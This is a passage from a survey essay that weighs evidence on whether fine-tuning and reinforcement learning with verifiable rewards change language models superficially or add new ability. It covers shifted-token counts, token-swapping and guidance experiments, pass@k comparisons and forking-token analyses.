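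Engineers who train models by reinforcement learning face the same difficulty. They use responses from a slightly older version of the model to estimate whether an update is an improvement, and they want to know how wrong the estimate could be. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate that for 4,096 tokens, with no per-token KL divergence above 0.0001, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward being estimated can't exceed 1. Their own tighter bounds give about 4 in an illustrative case, which is still too large to guarantee that the update is an improvement.

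The counts from chat models are far too large for these guarantees to apply. Lin and colleagues found that 7.8 per cent of tokens shifted in Llama-2, which is about 16 tokens in a 200-token reply. If tuning moved just 7 percentage points of probability at each, the sum would exceed 1.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add that the effect of a shift depends on its position. In their bound on the training error, the weight on a shift is proportional to the number of tokens still to come, because an early deviation changes the prefix for every later token. They conclude that early tokens are critical branching points and that late ones have little downstream effect. This is reasonable as a worst case for the text that follows, but it doesn't rank tokens by their effect on the outcome. For example, the last digit of a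 numerical answer can decide whether the answer is right, even though almost no text follows it.

All these bounds guarantee that a small sum means a small change, but they don't rule out a small change when the sum is large. In the "let's" example, the sum could easily reach 30 with no effect on refusals. Price and colleagues observe that even two copies of the same model can produce meaningfully different distributions over whole responses when they run on different software, because batching and numerical calculation differ. They also note that two models can be about equally accurate and still differ a good deal in style and length.

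### What agreement after a fork means

Most counts of shifted tokens take their prefixes from the tuned model's own response. *Sparse but Critical* treats that response as a "reference path" and uses the comparison between the two models to measure how the base model would need to adapt to follow it. A count of shifted tokens therefore estimates how many corrections the base model would need to reproduce one particular response. That number can be one even if the base model would seldom write the response unaided.

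In the refusal example, the models agree at 199 of the 200 positions. All 199 come after the opening, when the base model is continuing a reply that already begins with "Sorry". This agreement shows that the base model can continue a refusal, but not that it would have started one, since it opens differently nine times out of ten.

The same problem affects words that carry knowledge. Bigelow and colleagues describe a model that is asked for the British head of state and writes the current year first. If it writes 2021, it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, King Charles. Suppose tuning changed the year from 2021 to 2024. The shifted token would be part of the date, and "Charles" would be unshifted, because the base model would also name Charles after reading 2024. Anyone who looked only at the name's position would conclude that tuning had not affected the answer. Likewise,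 the unshifted "Chihuahua" in the dog-breed answer from Lin and colleagues doesn't show what the base model would have named if it had written the beginning of the answer itself.

The growing agreement later in a response, which Lin and colleagues took as further support, has the same weakness. Agreement would grow in the same way whether the first few tokens were a greeting or a decision to refuse.

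Some of the later studies count along the base model's responses, which has the same problem in reverse. Suppose the base model opens with "Sure" and goes on to help. The tuned model's most likely first token is "Sorry", so the models disagree at the first position. At the other 199 positions, the tuned model is continuing a reply that begins with "Sure", and in this example it agrees with the base model at every one. The share of shifted tokens is again 0.5 per cent, but here the agreement shows only that the tuned model can continue a reply it would rarely have begun. The identity avoids both problems because it switches models at each position and lets one of them finish.

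The identity averages over every prefix the tuned model might write, but greedy decoding follows only one path. In the example, the tuned model opens without a refusal in one sample out of ten. Greedy decoding never produces those responses, so an analysis based on it also misses whatever tuning changed in them.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a change. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a low average divergence puts no limit on the divergence at any single prefix. Their proof uses a rare prefix where the divergence is 1, with zero divergence everywhere else. As the prefix becomes rarer, the average approaches zero, but the divergence at that prefix stays at 1. Safety training is often meant to affect rare requests. Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks for something dangerous, and tuning shifts only the opening token of the replies to those prompts. If each reply is 200 tokens long,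 only 0.005 per cent of all tokens shift, yet refusals of the dangerous requests still rise from 14 to 86 per cent.

### Specialist training with an even lower count

The refusal example is invented. A real test of the inference would check whether many tokens shift under a kind of training that everyone agrees changes more than style. Continual pretraining is a good candidate because it resumes next-token training on text from one field to add knowledge.

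In *ADEPT*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained four base models in this way, separately on medical and mathematical text. To protect what the models already knew, they copied the layers that mattered least for general ability, froze the originals and trained only the copies, with the slowest learning in the parts most important for general knowledge. They compared this method with ordinary training of all the parameters. They then applied the cut-offs of Lin and colleagues to text from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in English.

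| Field | Parameters trained | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | copied layers only | 88.78% | 9.04% | 2.18% |
| Medicine | all | 75.59% | 18.80% | 5.61% |
| Mathematics | copied layers only | 91.51% | 7.25% | 1.24% |
| Mathematics | all | 85.45% | 10.18% | 4.37% |

The results of training on the copied layers suggest that a low count of shifted tokens is not enough to make a change superficial. This training shifted far fewer tokens than the 5 to 8 per cent that Lin and colleagues reported for chat models, yet it raised the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on school mathematics problems from 57.6 to 70.5 per cent. Llama-3-8B rose from 35.6 to 61.8 per cent on a Chinese medical examination, though some of that gain probably reflects better Chinese, in which the model was already weak.

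More shifted tokens did not mean more learning either. Training all the parameters on mathematical text shifted three and a half times as many tokens as training the copied layers, but it gave lower scores on the school problems for all four models. Two of them scored below the untrained base model.

Zhang and colleagues report that most of the shifted tokens were terms from the field, such as "diagnosis", "tumor" and "therapy" in medicine and "theorem" and "equation" in mathematics. Their word clouds call for some caution because the size of each word reflects how far it rose in rank. This favours technical terms, which can rise from a very low rank to first place, while common words usually start near the top. Lin and colleagues instead listed the words that shifted most often.

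Another limit of the comparison with chat tuning is that continual pretraining doesn't teach a model to greet users or organise an answer, so there is little reason for it to shift words of style. The text used for the count matters even more. The researchers counted shifted tokens on MMLU, where accuracy moved by less than a quarter of a percentage point when they trained only the copied layers and fell by 2 to 6 points when they trained all the parameters. Fewer shifts did go with a smaller change in results on that test, but the large gains were on other tests. A low count on general questions is evidently a poor measure of what a model has learned in medicine or mathematics, and by the same reasoning a low count on everyday chat is a poor measure of how it responds to dangerous requests.

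A defender of the superficial view can also fairly reply that the original argument required the shifted tokens to be both few and words of style, and "diagnosis" is not a word of style. *ADEPT* undermines the use of the percentage by itself, which is how people often cite it, but does not affect the argument from word type. The objection to that argument comes from the refusal example, where the shifted word is "Sorry".

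### Possibility and frequency

The strongest objection to this argument is that it shows only what could happen. The refusal example used 0.95 and 0.05 to make the opening decisive. With 0.55 and 0.45, the same shift would raise refusals by 8 percentage points rather than 72. The identity holds in both cases, so it doesn't establish which is closer to a real model. Perhaps most of the shifted tokens in real responses are like "let's".

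There is some reason to expect many token shifts to have little effect. Bigelow and colleagues expected most of the likely alternatives at any position to change only surface features, though they were studying the exceptions. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) examined how the probabilities of tokens in a model's reasoning change when the model is given extra information it would not normally have. The largest changes were mostly in what the paper calls highly substitutable words, including "But", "So", "Let", "Wait" and "Therefore". Many of the same words appeared among both the large increases and the large decreases in probability. The lists of the 100 most frequent tokens in each group had 80 in common with one kind of extra information and 72 with another. Where another word would usually do just as well, shifting the token has almost no effect, and the change at that position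 is superficial.

This evidence is suggestive at most. It compares different inputs to a model, so it doesn't show which words tuning shifts. And "substitutable" describes how the words look to a reader, which doesn't establish whether replacing "Wait" with "So" would change the final answer. The only way to find out is to have the model continue from each word.

Defenders of the view that the change is superficial can also cite the findings about small training sets and short prompts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues bring together, which the objections to counting tokens don't affect. But a very short instruction can also change behaviour a lot, as would one telling a model to begin every reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry".

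Settling the dispute therefore requires measuring the second factor at the positions that tuning shifts. Besides resampling, researchers can swap tokens between the two models and check whether the results change accordingly. *Sparse but Critical* did this and recovered the gains from reinforcement learning by inserting a small share of the tuned model's tokens. Such experiments can show that a few tokens changed what a model does, but not that the model learned to do anything new. In the worked example, the base model already refuses 95 times in 100 once the opening is in place, and tuning only makes it much more likely to produce that opening.

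## The view that the change is large in effect but adds no new ability

The third view is that a few tokens can decide whether a model reaches the right answer, but training only makes the model choose those tokens more often. Akgül and colleagues argue for this most fully. They describe the effect of RLVR on mathematical reasoning as "sparse policy selection", where a policy is the rule a model uses to pick its next token.

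### How far down the list training reaches

Akgül and colleagues applied their top-five cut-off to four pairs of models on MATH-500, following solutions each pair's base model generated by greedy decoding. Three of the tuned models were trained with GRPO and one with PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Pair | Disagreements within the base model's top five | Disagreements outside it | Mean base rank of the tuned model's choice |
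|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 2.09% of positions | 0.02% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 1.03% | 0.01% | 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 3.96% | 0.12% | 2.39 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 2.29% | 0.02% | 2.25 |

The paper reports in its text that no tokens fall outside the top five, but its table shows some. The discrepancy is small but not quite negligible. Those tokens make up about 1 per cent of the disagreements in the GRPO pairs and 3 per cent in the PPO pair, where a 1,000-token solution would contain one such token on average.

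Where the two models' top tokens differ, the trained model's choice can rank no higher than second in the base model, so average ranks just above 2 mean that training usually promoted the base model's runner-up. The base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times as high at the reranked positions as at the unchanged ones, which suggests that the runner-up often had a real chance of being sampled before training. *Sparse but Critical* also found that the two models' likely candidates largely overlap.

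### Swapping the tokens

To test whether these disagreements cause the gain in accuracy, Akgül and colleagues generated text greedily from the base model, replacing its token with the tuned model's first choice wherever the two differed. The score matched the tuned model's exactly in all four pairs. They conclude that the tuned model's entire advantage comes from this small set of tokens.

Greedy decoding almost guarantees that match. The first token is always the tuned model's top choice, because the procedure replaces the base model's choice wherever the two differ. The prefix is then the same as the tuned model's own, so the same thing happens at every later position. The result is the tuned model's own solution, apart from numerical noise. It would have earned the same score even if the models had disagreed at 60 per cent of positions, so we can infer very little from the exact match.

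The count itself is more informative, since it could have been much higher. So is a control in which the researchers inserted a random token from the base model's top 20. Accuracy then stayed at the base model's level or fell, so just disturbing the base model at these points doesn't help. The control is weak, though, because many of those tokens, such as the fifteenth most likely, will often make no sense.

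The third experiment used the base model's uncertainty, rather than the disagreements, to decide where to intervene. The researchers inserted the tuned model's first choice wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 and left every other position alone, even where the two models disagreed. This affected between 1.2 and 8.3 per cent of tokens. It matched the tuned model on the 7-billion-parameter GRPO pair, came close on the PPO pair and improved substantially on the base model in the other two. The procedure didn't guarantee this result, so it is fair evidence that the disagreements that matter are mostly where the base model is uncertain.

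Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, avoid the circularity in another way, by sampling from the base model. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO, and tested both on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At the roughly 4 per cent of positions where the two models' most probable tokens differed, they inserted the tuned model's token. Everywhere else they sampled a token from the base model's distribution, so the text could at any point diverge from what the tuned model would have written.

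| Who chooses the tokens | Correct answers per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, after the fixed first word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the tuned model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| Tuned model alone | 19.3% |

The tuned model's tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain, with a 95 per cent interval from 77 to 109. The tuned model usually begins with "Alright", as does every response in the last four rows. The middle row is a better control than random tokens because it separates the benefit of choosing the tuned model's token from the benefit of not sampling at a doubtful position. The difference is 3.7 points out of a total gain of 8.4.

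These experiments all support the claim that a few token choices have a large effect. They give weaker support to the claim that training added no ability, because the tuned model supplied the tokens in every experiment. Knowing which token to pick at 4 per cent of positions could be the ability the base model lacked. A better test would take the tokens from a source that could not have solved the problem, or use no tuned model.

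### A guide that knows less than the model it guides

*Nudging* (2024) comes close to the first of these tests, though it is about instruction-following, not long reasoning. A large base model writes the response. Whenever the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, a much smaller tuned model supplies the next word, and then the base model continues. In most tasks the tuned model wrote only about 10 per cent of the tokens, largely list markers and transitions such as "So" and "Here".

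The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The large Llama-2 model has 70 billion parameters and the small one has 7 billion. The large Gemma-2 model has 27 billion and the small one has 2 billion.

| Task | Family | Large base model | Small guide | Large base model with guide | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-2 | 10.0 | 25.5 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
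| | Gemma-2 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 74.6 | 85.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama-2 | 26.6 | 40.9 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| | Gemma-2 | 17.7 | 57.5 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| Joining the last letters of words | Llama-2 | 1.3 | 7.3 | 38.7 | 31.3 |
| | Gemma-2 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |
| Working out dates | Llama-2 | 44.7 | 33.9 | 47.7 | 48.8 |
| | Gemma-2 | 12.5 | 30.4 | 49.9 | 69.6 |
| Average of 11 tasks | Llama-2 | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
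| | Gemma-2 | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |

The base models' own scores are a poor point of comparison. Gemma's 17.7 per cent on MMLU is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so the model was evidently failing to answer rather than giving wrong answers. Comparing the pair with the guide alone is more useful. Llama-2's guide solves a quarter of the school mathematics problems by itself, while the large base model solves nearly half with the guide's help. The guide's own ability can hardly account for the extra correct answers.

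The evidence is stronger when the two models come from different families. When Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter chat model guided the base version of Gemma-2-27B, the pair solved 65.3 per cent of the school mathematics problems and answered 67.0 per cent of the MMLU questions correctly, while the guide alone scored 25.5 and 40.9. When the researchers varied the size of each model, the results depended heavily on the size of the base model and only slightly on that of the guide.

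*Nudging* also outperformed URIAL, the fixed prompt from Lin and colleagues, averaging 57.9 against 47.6 for Llama-2 and 70.3 against 59.8 for Gemma-2. Apparently, supplying words when the base model needs them helps more than giving examples at the start. *Nudging* also beat proxy tuning, an earlier method that adjusts the large model's whole distribution at every position by the difference between a small tuned model and its base version.

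The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best results for each family, although scores were fairly stable between 0.2 and 0.5. The guided model also doesn't always match the large tuned model. Gemma's large tuned model scores 20 points higher than the guided one on the date problems and 11 points higher on school mathematics. The small guide may make worse choices, but tuning may also have given the large model something that a few inserted words cannot.

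### Learning the choices without reinforcement learning

Akgül and colleagues tried to show that the change is simple as well as sparse. They froze the base model, attached a small set of extra parameters called a LoRA adapter, and trained the adapter on 100 problems to bring the model's predictions close to the tuned model's. The adapter had between 0.27 and 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base model, and it matched the tuned model's accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K in all four pairs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter of 688,000 parameters raised accuracy from 23.3 to 48.2 per cent, compared with 49.2 per cent for the tuned model.

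This shows how compactly we can write the change down, but not whether the base model already had the ability. The adapter learned from the tuned model's own solutions, so it could have picked up new skills from them as easily as a preference among old ones.

ReasonMaxxer, their alternative to reinforcement learning, is a stronger test because it uses no tuned model. It works as follows:

1. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems.
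2. The researchers keep 50 problems for which some of the solutions are right and some are wrong, which gives 1,000 solutions.
3. They mark the positions where the base model's entropy is high, roughly the top few per cent.
4. At those positions, training raises the probability of the tokens in correct solutions and lowers that of the tokens in incorrect ones. Everywhere else, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base version.

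The next table compares the result with the best publicly released RL-trained version of each base model. The scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| Base model | Base | Best RL version | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of RL | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | 28.2 | $200 | $4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 48.5 | 47.2 | $6,300 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9 | 46.1 | 46.3 | $600 | $5 |
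| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 43.6 | 44.0 | $103,000 | $25 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6 | 5.5 | 8.9 | $600 | $8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9 | 35.6 | 40.1 | $2,268 | $4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9 | 20.0 | 27.8 | $100 | $4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 40.6 | 47.6 | $4,600 | $4 |

Several of the RL costs are estimates from published training scripts, including the $103,000. Even a large error there would leave ReasonMaxxer far cheaper.

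ReasonMaxxer's 7-point lead over the RL version on Qwen3-4B comes entirely from one test set, AMC 2023, and the two methods are level on the other five. On AMC 2023 the RL version scores 5.0 per cent, while the base model scores 21.6. The same RL version solves 74.6 per cent of MATH-500, so its low AMC score looks more like a problem with answer format or length than with mathematics. The Qwen2.5 rows are the cleanest comparison, and in those ReasonMaxxer is within 1.3 points of the best RL version.

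Fifty problems can't teach a model much mathematics, and every solution in the training set was the base model's own. Since this training still matched full RLVR, the natural explanation is that both methods mostly teach the model to choose better among things it already does. Another experiment fits this explanation. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on only correct solutions, its MATH-500 score rose from 29.8 to 39.8 per cent. Including incorrect solutions raised it to 50.2 per cent, so learning which tokens to avoid helped about as much as learning which to prefer. The explanation also fits Mistral-7B, whose base version solved none of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level questions, and still solved none after training with RL or ReasonMaxxer.

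However, equal averages don't show that the two kinds of training produce the same ability. The models could be solving different problems, and a longer RL run might teach a model things that 50 problems could not.

### Twenty forks

A more basic objection to the count is that Akgül and colleagues measured rank at one position at a time. A solution can consist entirely of highly ranked tokens, and the base model may still be unable to produce the whole solution.

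Take a problem whose solution passes through 20 forks. At each one the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.3, perhaps behind a wrong token with 0.5. If all 20 are necessary, the probability that the base model gets through is

$$0.3^{20} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-11}$$

or about 3.5 in 100 billion. It would need some 29 billion attempts on average. Now let training raise each 0.3 to 0.95. The probability becomes $0.95^{20}$, which is about 0.36. If the solution is 2,000 tokens long, training has changed 1 per cent of them, and each had a base rank of 2. By the measures in the first table this is a modest reranking with nothing outside the top five. But the tuned model now solves, in about one attempt in three, a problem that the base model would never have solved in practice. It would be strange to insist that it had gained no ability.

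Averaging over tokens can also hide how unlikely a whole solution is. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the perplexity of a tuned model's solutions to two AIME problems under its base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, and it is 1 for a text that the model predicts with certainty. The tuned model's solutions had low perplexity, like those the base model was most inclined to write, and the researchers took this as evidence that the base model could already produce them. In the example above, if the base model is certain of the other 1,980 tokens, the perplexity of the solution is $\exp(24.1/2000)$, or 1.012, which is almost the minimum even though the base model has practically no chance of writing that solution.

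A defender of the third view can reasonably reply that the calculation follows a single path. Any particular text of 2,000 tokens is very improbable, including the ones a model writes. The base model's chance of success is the total probability of all the texts that end in the right answer. Most problems allow several methods, many wordings, and some chance to notice a mistake and recover. If only 5 of the 20 forks are necessary, the base model succeeds once in about 410 attempts, and 1,024 attempts give it a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. If all 20 matter but several tokens at each fork can still lead to the right answer, with a combined probability of 0.8, it succeeds once in about 87 attempts.

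GRPO also limits what RLVR could have learned in the 20-fork case, because it compares a small group of attempts at the same problem. A group of $G$ attempts contains no success with probability $(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the chance of success per attempt, and a group without a success gives little or no direct signal (Zhou, 2026, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*). With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups contain no success. At the 20-fork success rate of 3.5 in 100 billion, practically all groups contain none.

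That doesn't fully settle the question, because the model could learn the same choices from other problems. A problem with two such forks has a success rate of 9 per cent, so about half of groups of eight attempts would contain a success. If training on many two-fork problems made the right tokens more likely in general, the model could become able to solve the 20-fork problem without ever having solved it in training. The obvious way to find out whether this happens is to give the base model many attempts.

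### Many attempts

Researchers test this using pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. For a single problem it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that one attempt is correct. A model can lead at $k=1$ and trail at larger $k$. Suppose a base model solves every problem in a set with probability 0.1 per attempt, while the tuned model always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The tuned model leads by 50 per cent to 10 per cent on a single attempt, but the base model is ahead by the seventh attempt and eventually solves nearly everything.

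Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when both were allowed tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its tuned version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that its tuned version could. In the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. The measure can detect new ability, since a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions stayed well above its base version at every number of attempts tested.

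They caution that with a large enough $k$ even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution, so success is meaningful only within a realistic number of attempts, which they take to be 128 or 1,024. This also answers the 20-fork argument for the problems they tested, because a base model that succeeds within 1,024 attempts is very unlikely to have had only a one-in-29-billion chance on each.

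However, a correct answer doesn't always come from correct reasoning. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64 per cent chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the tuned model for four of six. These results are reassuring, but the sample is very small.

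Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this their main objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, a tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence, because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it can't have memorised them. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and there was none on Minerva.

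A language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and inspected some of its verdicts by hand. It may still have been more likely to reject solutions that skip steps, which would lower a base model's score even where its reasoning was sound. At the least, their result shows that some of the base models' success on AIME after many attempts is luck, and that earlier comparisons on such problems overstate what the base model can do.

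Later work mostly finds that RLVR lets a model solve very few problems that it could not solve before, even with repeated attempts. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong under greedy decoding before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, though they were not very hard for it, since 23.5 per cent of its single attempts succeeded. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a much larger gain from better formatting.

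*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It divides each gain in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. Because eight attempts can miss a solvable problem by chance, the third part subtracts the problems only the starting model solved from those only the tuned model solved. This part contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the tuned model had solved and confirmed its advantage on five of them (3.5 per cent).

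Yang also looked for the decisive steps in 26 problems that the tuned model solved more reliably. For each problem, a language model identified the step that made one solution right and another wrong, and a second reader searched for that step in the starting model's other attempts and found it every time. In 17 of the 26 cases, the step also appeared in wrong attempts, which stated it but did not carry it through. This illustrates the third view, since the tuned model more consistently uses steps that the starting model already wrote.

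However, all 20 models started from versions that could already write long chains of reasoning, which most had learned to do from a stronger model. They had less to gain from RLVR than a plain base model has, so the result is only weak evidence about training that starts from a base model.

Even if RLVR only selects among existing solutions, that does not obviously explain why tuned models solve fewer problems than their base versions. Zhou traces the loss to problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but has a fair chance of solving at least once in 256. Most training groups for such a problem contain no success, so nothing reinforces the rare correct solution. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes the model more confident in general, and the rare solution may disappear before it is ever rewarded. When Zhou kept the model close to its base version only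 on these problems, it did better than a model trained with ordinary GRPO, both on single attempts and over many. The narrowing is therefore a side effect of the training method that researchers can reduce.

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their mixture of two models. At 256 attempts on the AIME problems, their base model solved 61.6 per cent, the tuned model 61.4 per cent, and the base model with the tuned model's tokens at disagreements 67.5 per cent. The mixture's lead over the tuned model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model falls just short. The tuned model's choices evidently remain useful when the rest of the text keeps the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't prove RL created solutions the base model lacked. Since they graded only final answers, lucky guesses could also account for some successes in all three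 conditions.

Two papers report that reinforcement learning (RL) can add new ability under the right conditions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of a model's ability, gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applied RL. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's level for models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. But the teacher brought in solutions from outside, so this gain resembles the one Yue and colleagues saw when a model learned from a stronger one more than it resembles a discovery by RL itself.

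*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) challenges this view more directly. It tested whether RL could teach a model to combine information in the prompt with knowledge it had memorised. When the model had first learned the component skills separately, the RL-trained version still outperformed the version without RL at 512 attempts. When earlier training had instead taught the combined task by rote, without sufficient component skills, the version without RL caught up by 32 attempts, and RL had only amplified existing abilities. The first case resembles the route from two-fork problems to 20-fork ones. The model could already do each step, and RL gave it the ability to combine the steps often enough to reach an answer.

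## Whether one token can settle an answer or a factual claim

All three views assume something about how much the rest of a response depends on a single token. Researchers can test this by resampling within one model to look for forking tokens, where a different choice would change the rest of the response. Resampling measures a token's effect, but not whether training shifted it.

### Resampling at every token

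Bigelow and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, using a method that they call Forking Paths Analysis:

1. The model answers a question by greedy decoding. The researchers call this response the base path, which has nothing to do with base models.
2. At every position they list the tokens that the model could plausibly have written, up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5 per cent.
3. The model writes 30 continuations from each of these tokens.
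4. A second language model reads the final answer off each continuation.
5. The researchers tally the answers into an outcome distribution for each token, then average these into one distribution for the position, giving likelier tokens more weight.

The result is a curve for each possible answer, showing how its probability changes as the response grows. Analyzing one response takes about a million tokens of sampling, so the study covers only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

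Bigelow and colleagues then looked for forks in two ways. First, they used change-point detection to look for sudden breaks in the curves. They measured the distance between the outcome distribution at each position and the one at the start, and estimated the probability that this series of distances has at least one break. Second, they used survival analysis to examine the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At each position, they added up the probabilities of the alternatives that would have changed the outcome distribution by a large amount, such as from 50 to 92 per cent when there are two possible answers. From these totals, they calculated the chance that a response reaches its end without the model writing any such token.

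| Task | What the model has to do | Items with a change point | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story towards one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| GSM8k | Solve school mathematics problems | 27% | 0.18 |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice mathematics problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
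| MMLU | Answer general-knowledge questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

One HotpotQA question is about a film and an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the start of the response, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, is the most likely outcome, at around 40 per cent. It remains the most likely until position 34, where the model writes "Mia". From then on, nearly every continuation ends with Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. The model then credits her with a film she wasn't in. If the model writes "Robin" at position 34 instead, the outcomes are completely different.

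This fork is real but not very surprising, since writing "Mia" comes close to stating the answer. A fork in a GSM8k problem is stranger. After the words "weekly consumption", the model can write either an opening bracket or "by". The bracket only introduces an aside, such as a unit, that the calculation doesn't need. Yet the most likely final answer is 3,528 after the bracket and 504 after "by". The first number is seven times the second, so the continuations after the bracket probably multiply by the seven days of the week an extra time. Both answers are wrong, and the right one, 21, was the most likely at the start but had disappeared partway through, so the choice of token here only affects which wrong answer is most likely.

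Many of the change points are less interesting than either of these, because they occur where the model states its answer. In a physics question from MMLU, the model writes an equation that works out to 8.9, the right option. When it states the result, it gives "9" a probability of 54 per cent and "8" 29 per cent, and it answers 9.8. The outcome curve breaks at that token. Change points in MMLU, AQuA and LastLetter cluster near the end of the response, and in LastLetter the outcome typically stays undecided until the answer itself. The 63 per cent at the bottom of the table therefore has little to do with hidden turning points in the reasoning.

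The percentages are also rough. The GSM8k result, eight items out of 30, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 14 to 44 per cent. Averaged over the tasks, about seven items in ten had no change point, and in most of those the model gave one outcome a high probability throughout. GPT-3.5 is also an old model that wrote short solutions. A newer reasoning model that checks its own work might correct its mistakes, or might have more forks because it writes more. Since OpenAI hasn't released the base version, outsiders can't tell which of these forks tuning created.

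The survival figures look more dramatic but are hard to take literally. In CoinFlip the answer is usually certain from the first word, yet a mean survival of 0.20 would mean that four in five responses contain a token that drastically changes the outcome. If 95 per cent of all responses to a question end in the same answer, the survival analysis counts a change as drastic only when the other answers reach at least a 42 per cent chance. At most about 12 per cent of responses can ever reach such a point, because otherwise the other answers would come up more than 5 per cent of the time. One possible cause of the mismatch is that Bigelow and colleagues weight each continuation by its own probability, although sampling already favours likely continuations. A few texts could then dominate the tally and make it much noisier than a sample of 30 should be.

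They also checked whether forks are just unlikely words that throw the model off course, and found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability of a change point at its position. That is a reason to doubt that a token's rank in a base model would identify forks either.

A follow-up with far more samples suggests that the large forks are real but few. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested two open models with 8 billion parameters, one tuned for chat and one for reasoning, on 100 questions from MMLU. They drew 200 continuations, compared with 30 in the original study, and 1,000 on two questions. The estimated probability of an answer has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points with 30 samples and at most 3.5 with 200. As the samples accumulated, the jagged curves became smooth almost everywhere, though a few sharp jumps remained. The remaining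 variation between runs was about what chance would produce. The analysis of jumps above 20 percentage points covers only 21 questions, so most questions apparently had none that large.

### Tokens that ruin a solution

Mathematics suits this kind of work because a program can check the answers. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked for the token after which a wrong solution can no longer be corrected. (This is a different group from the one that counted shifted tokens in chat models.) Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, looked for the tokens that a correct solution needs. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for sudden drops in the chance of success, in both right and wrong solutions.

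| | Critical token (2024) | Critical token for fine-tuning (2025) | Cliff token (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions examined | Wrong ones | Correct ones from greedy decoding | One sampled solution per problem |
| Definition | The first token after which no continuation is right, with under 5% right after every later token | The model's second and third choices at that position both lead to a wrong answer | The share of correct continuations falls by at least 18 to 24 points, depending on the noise |
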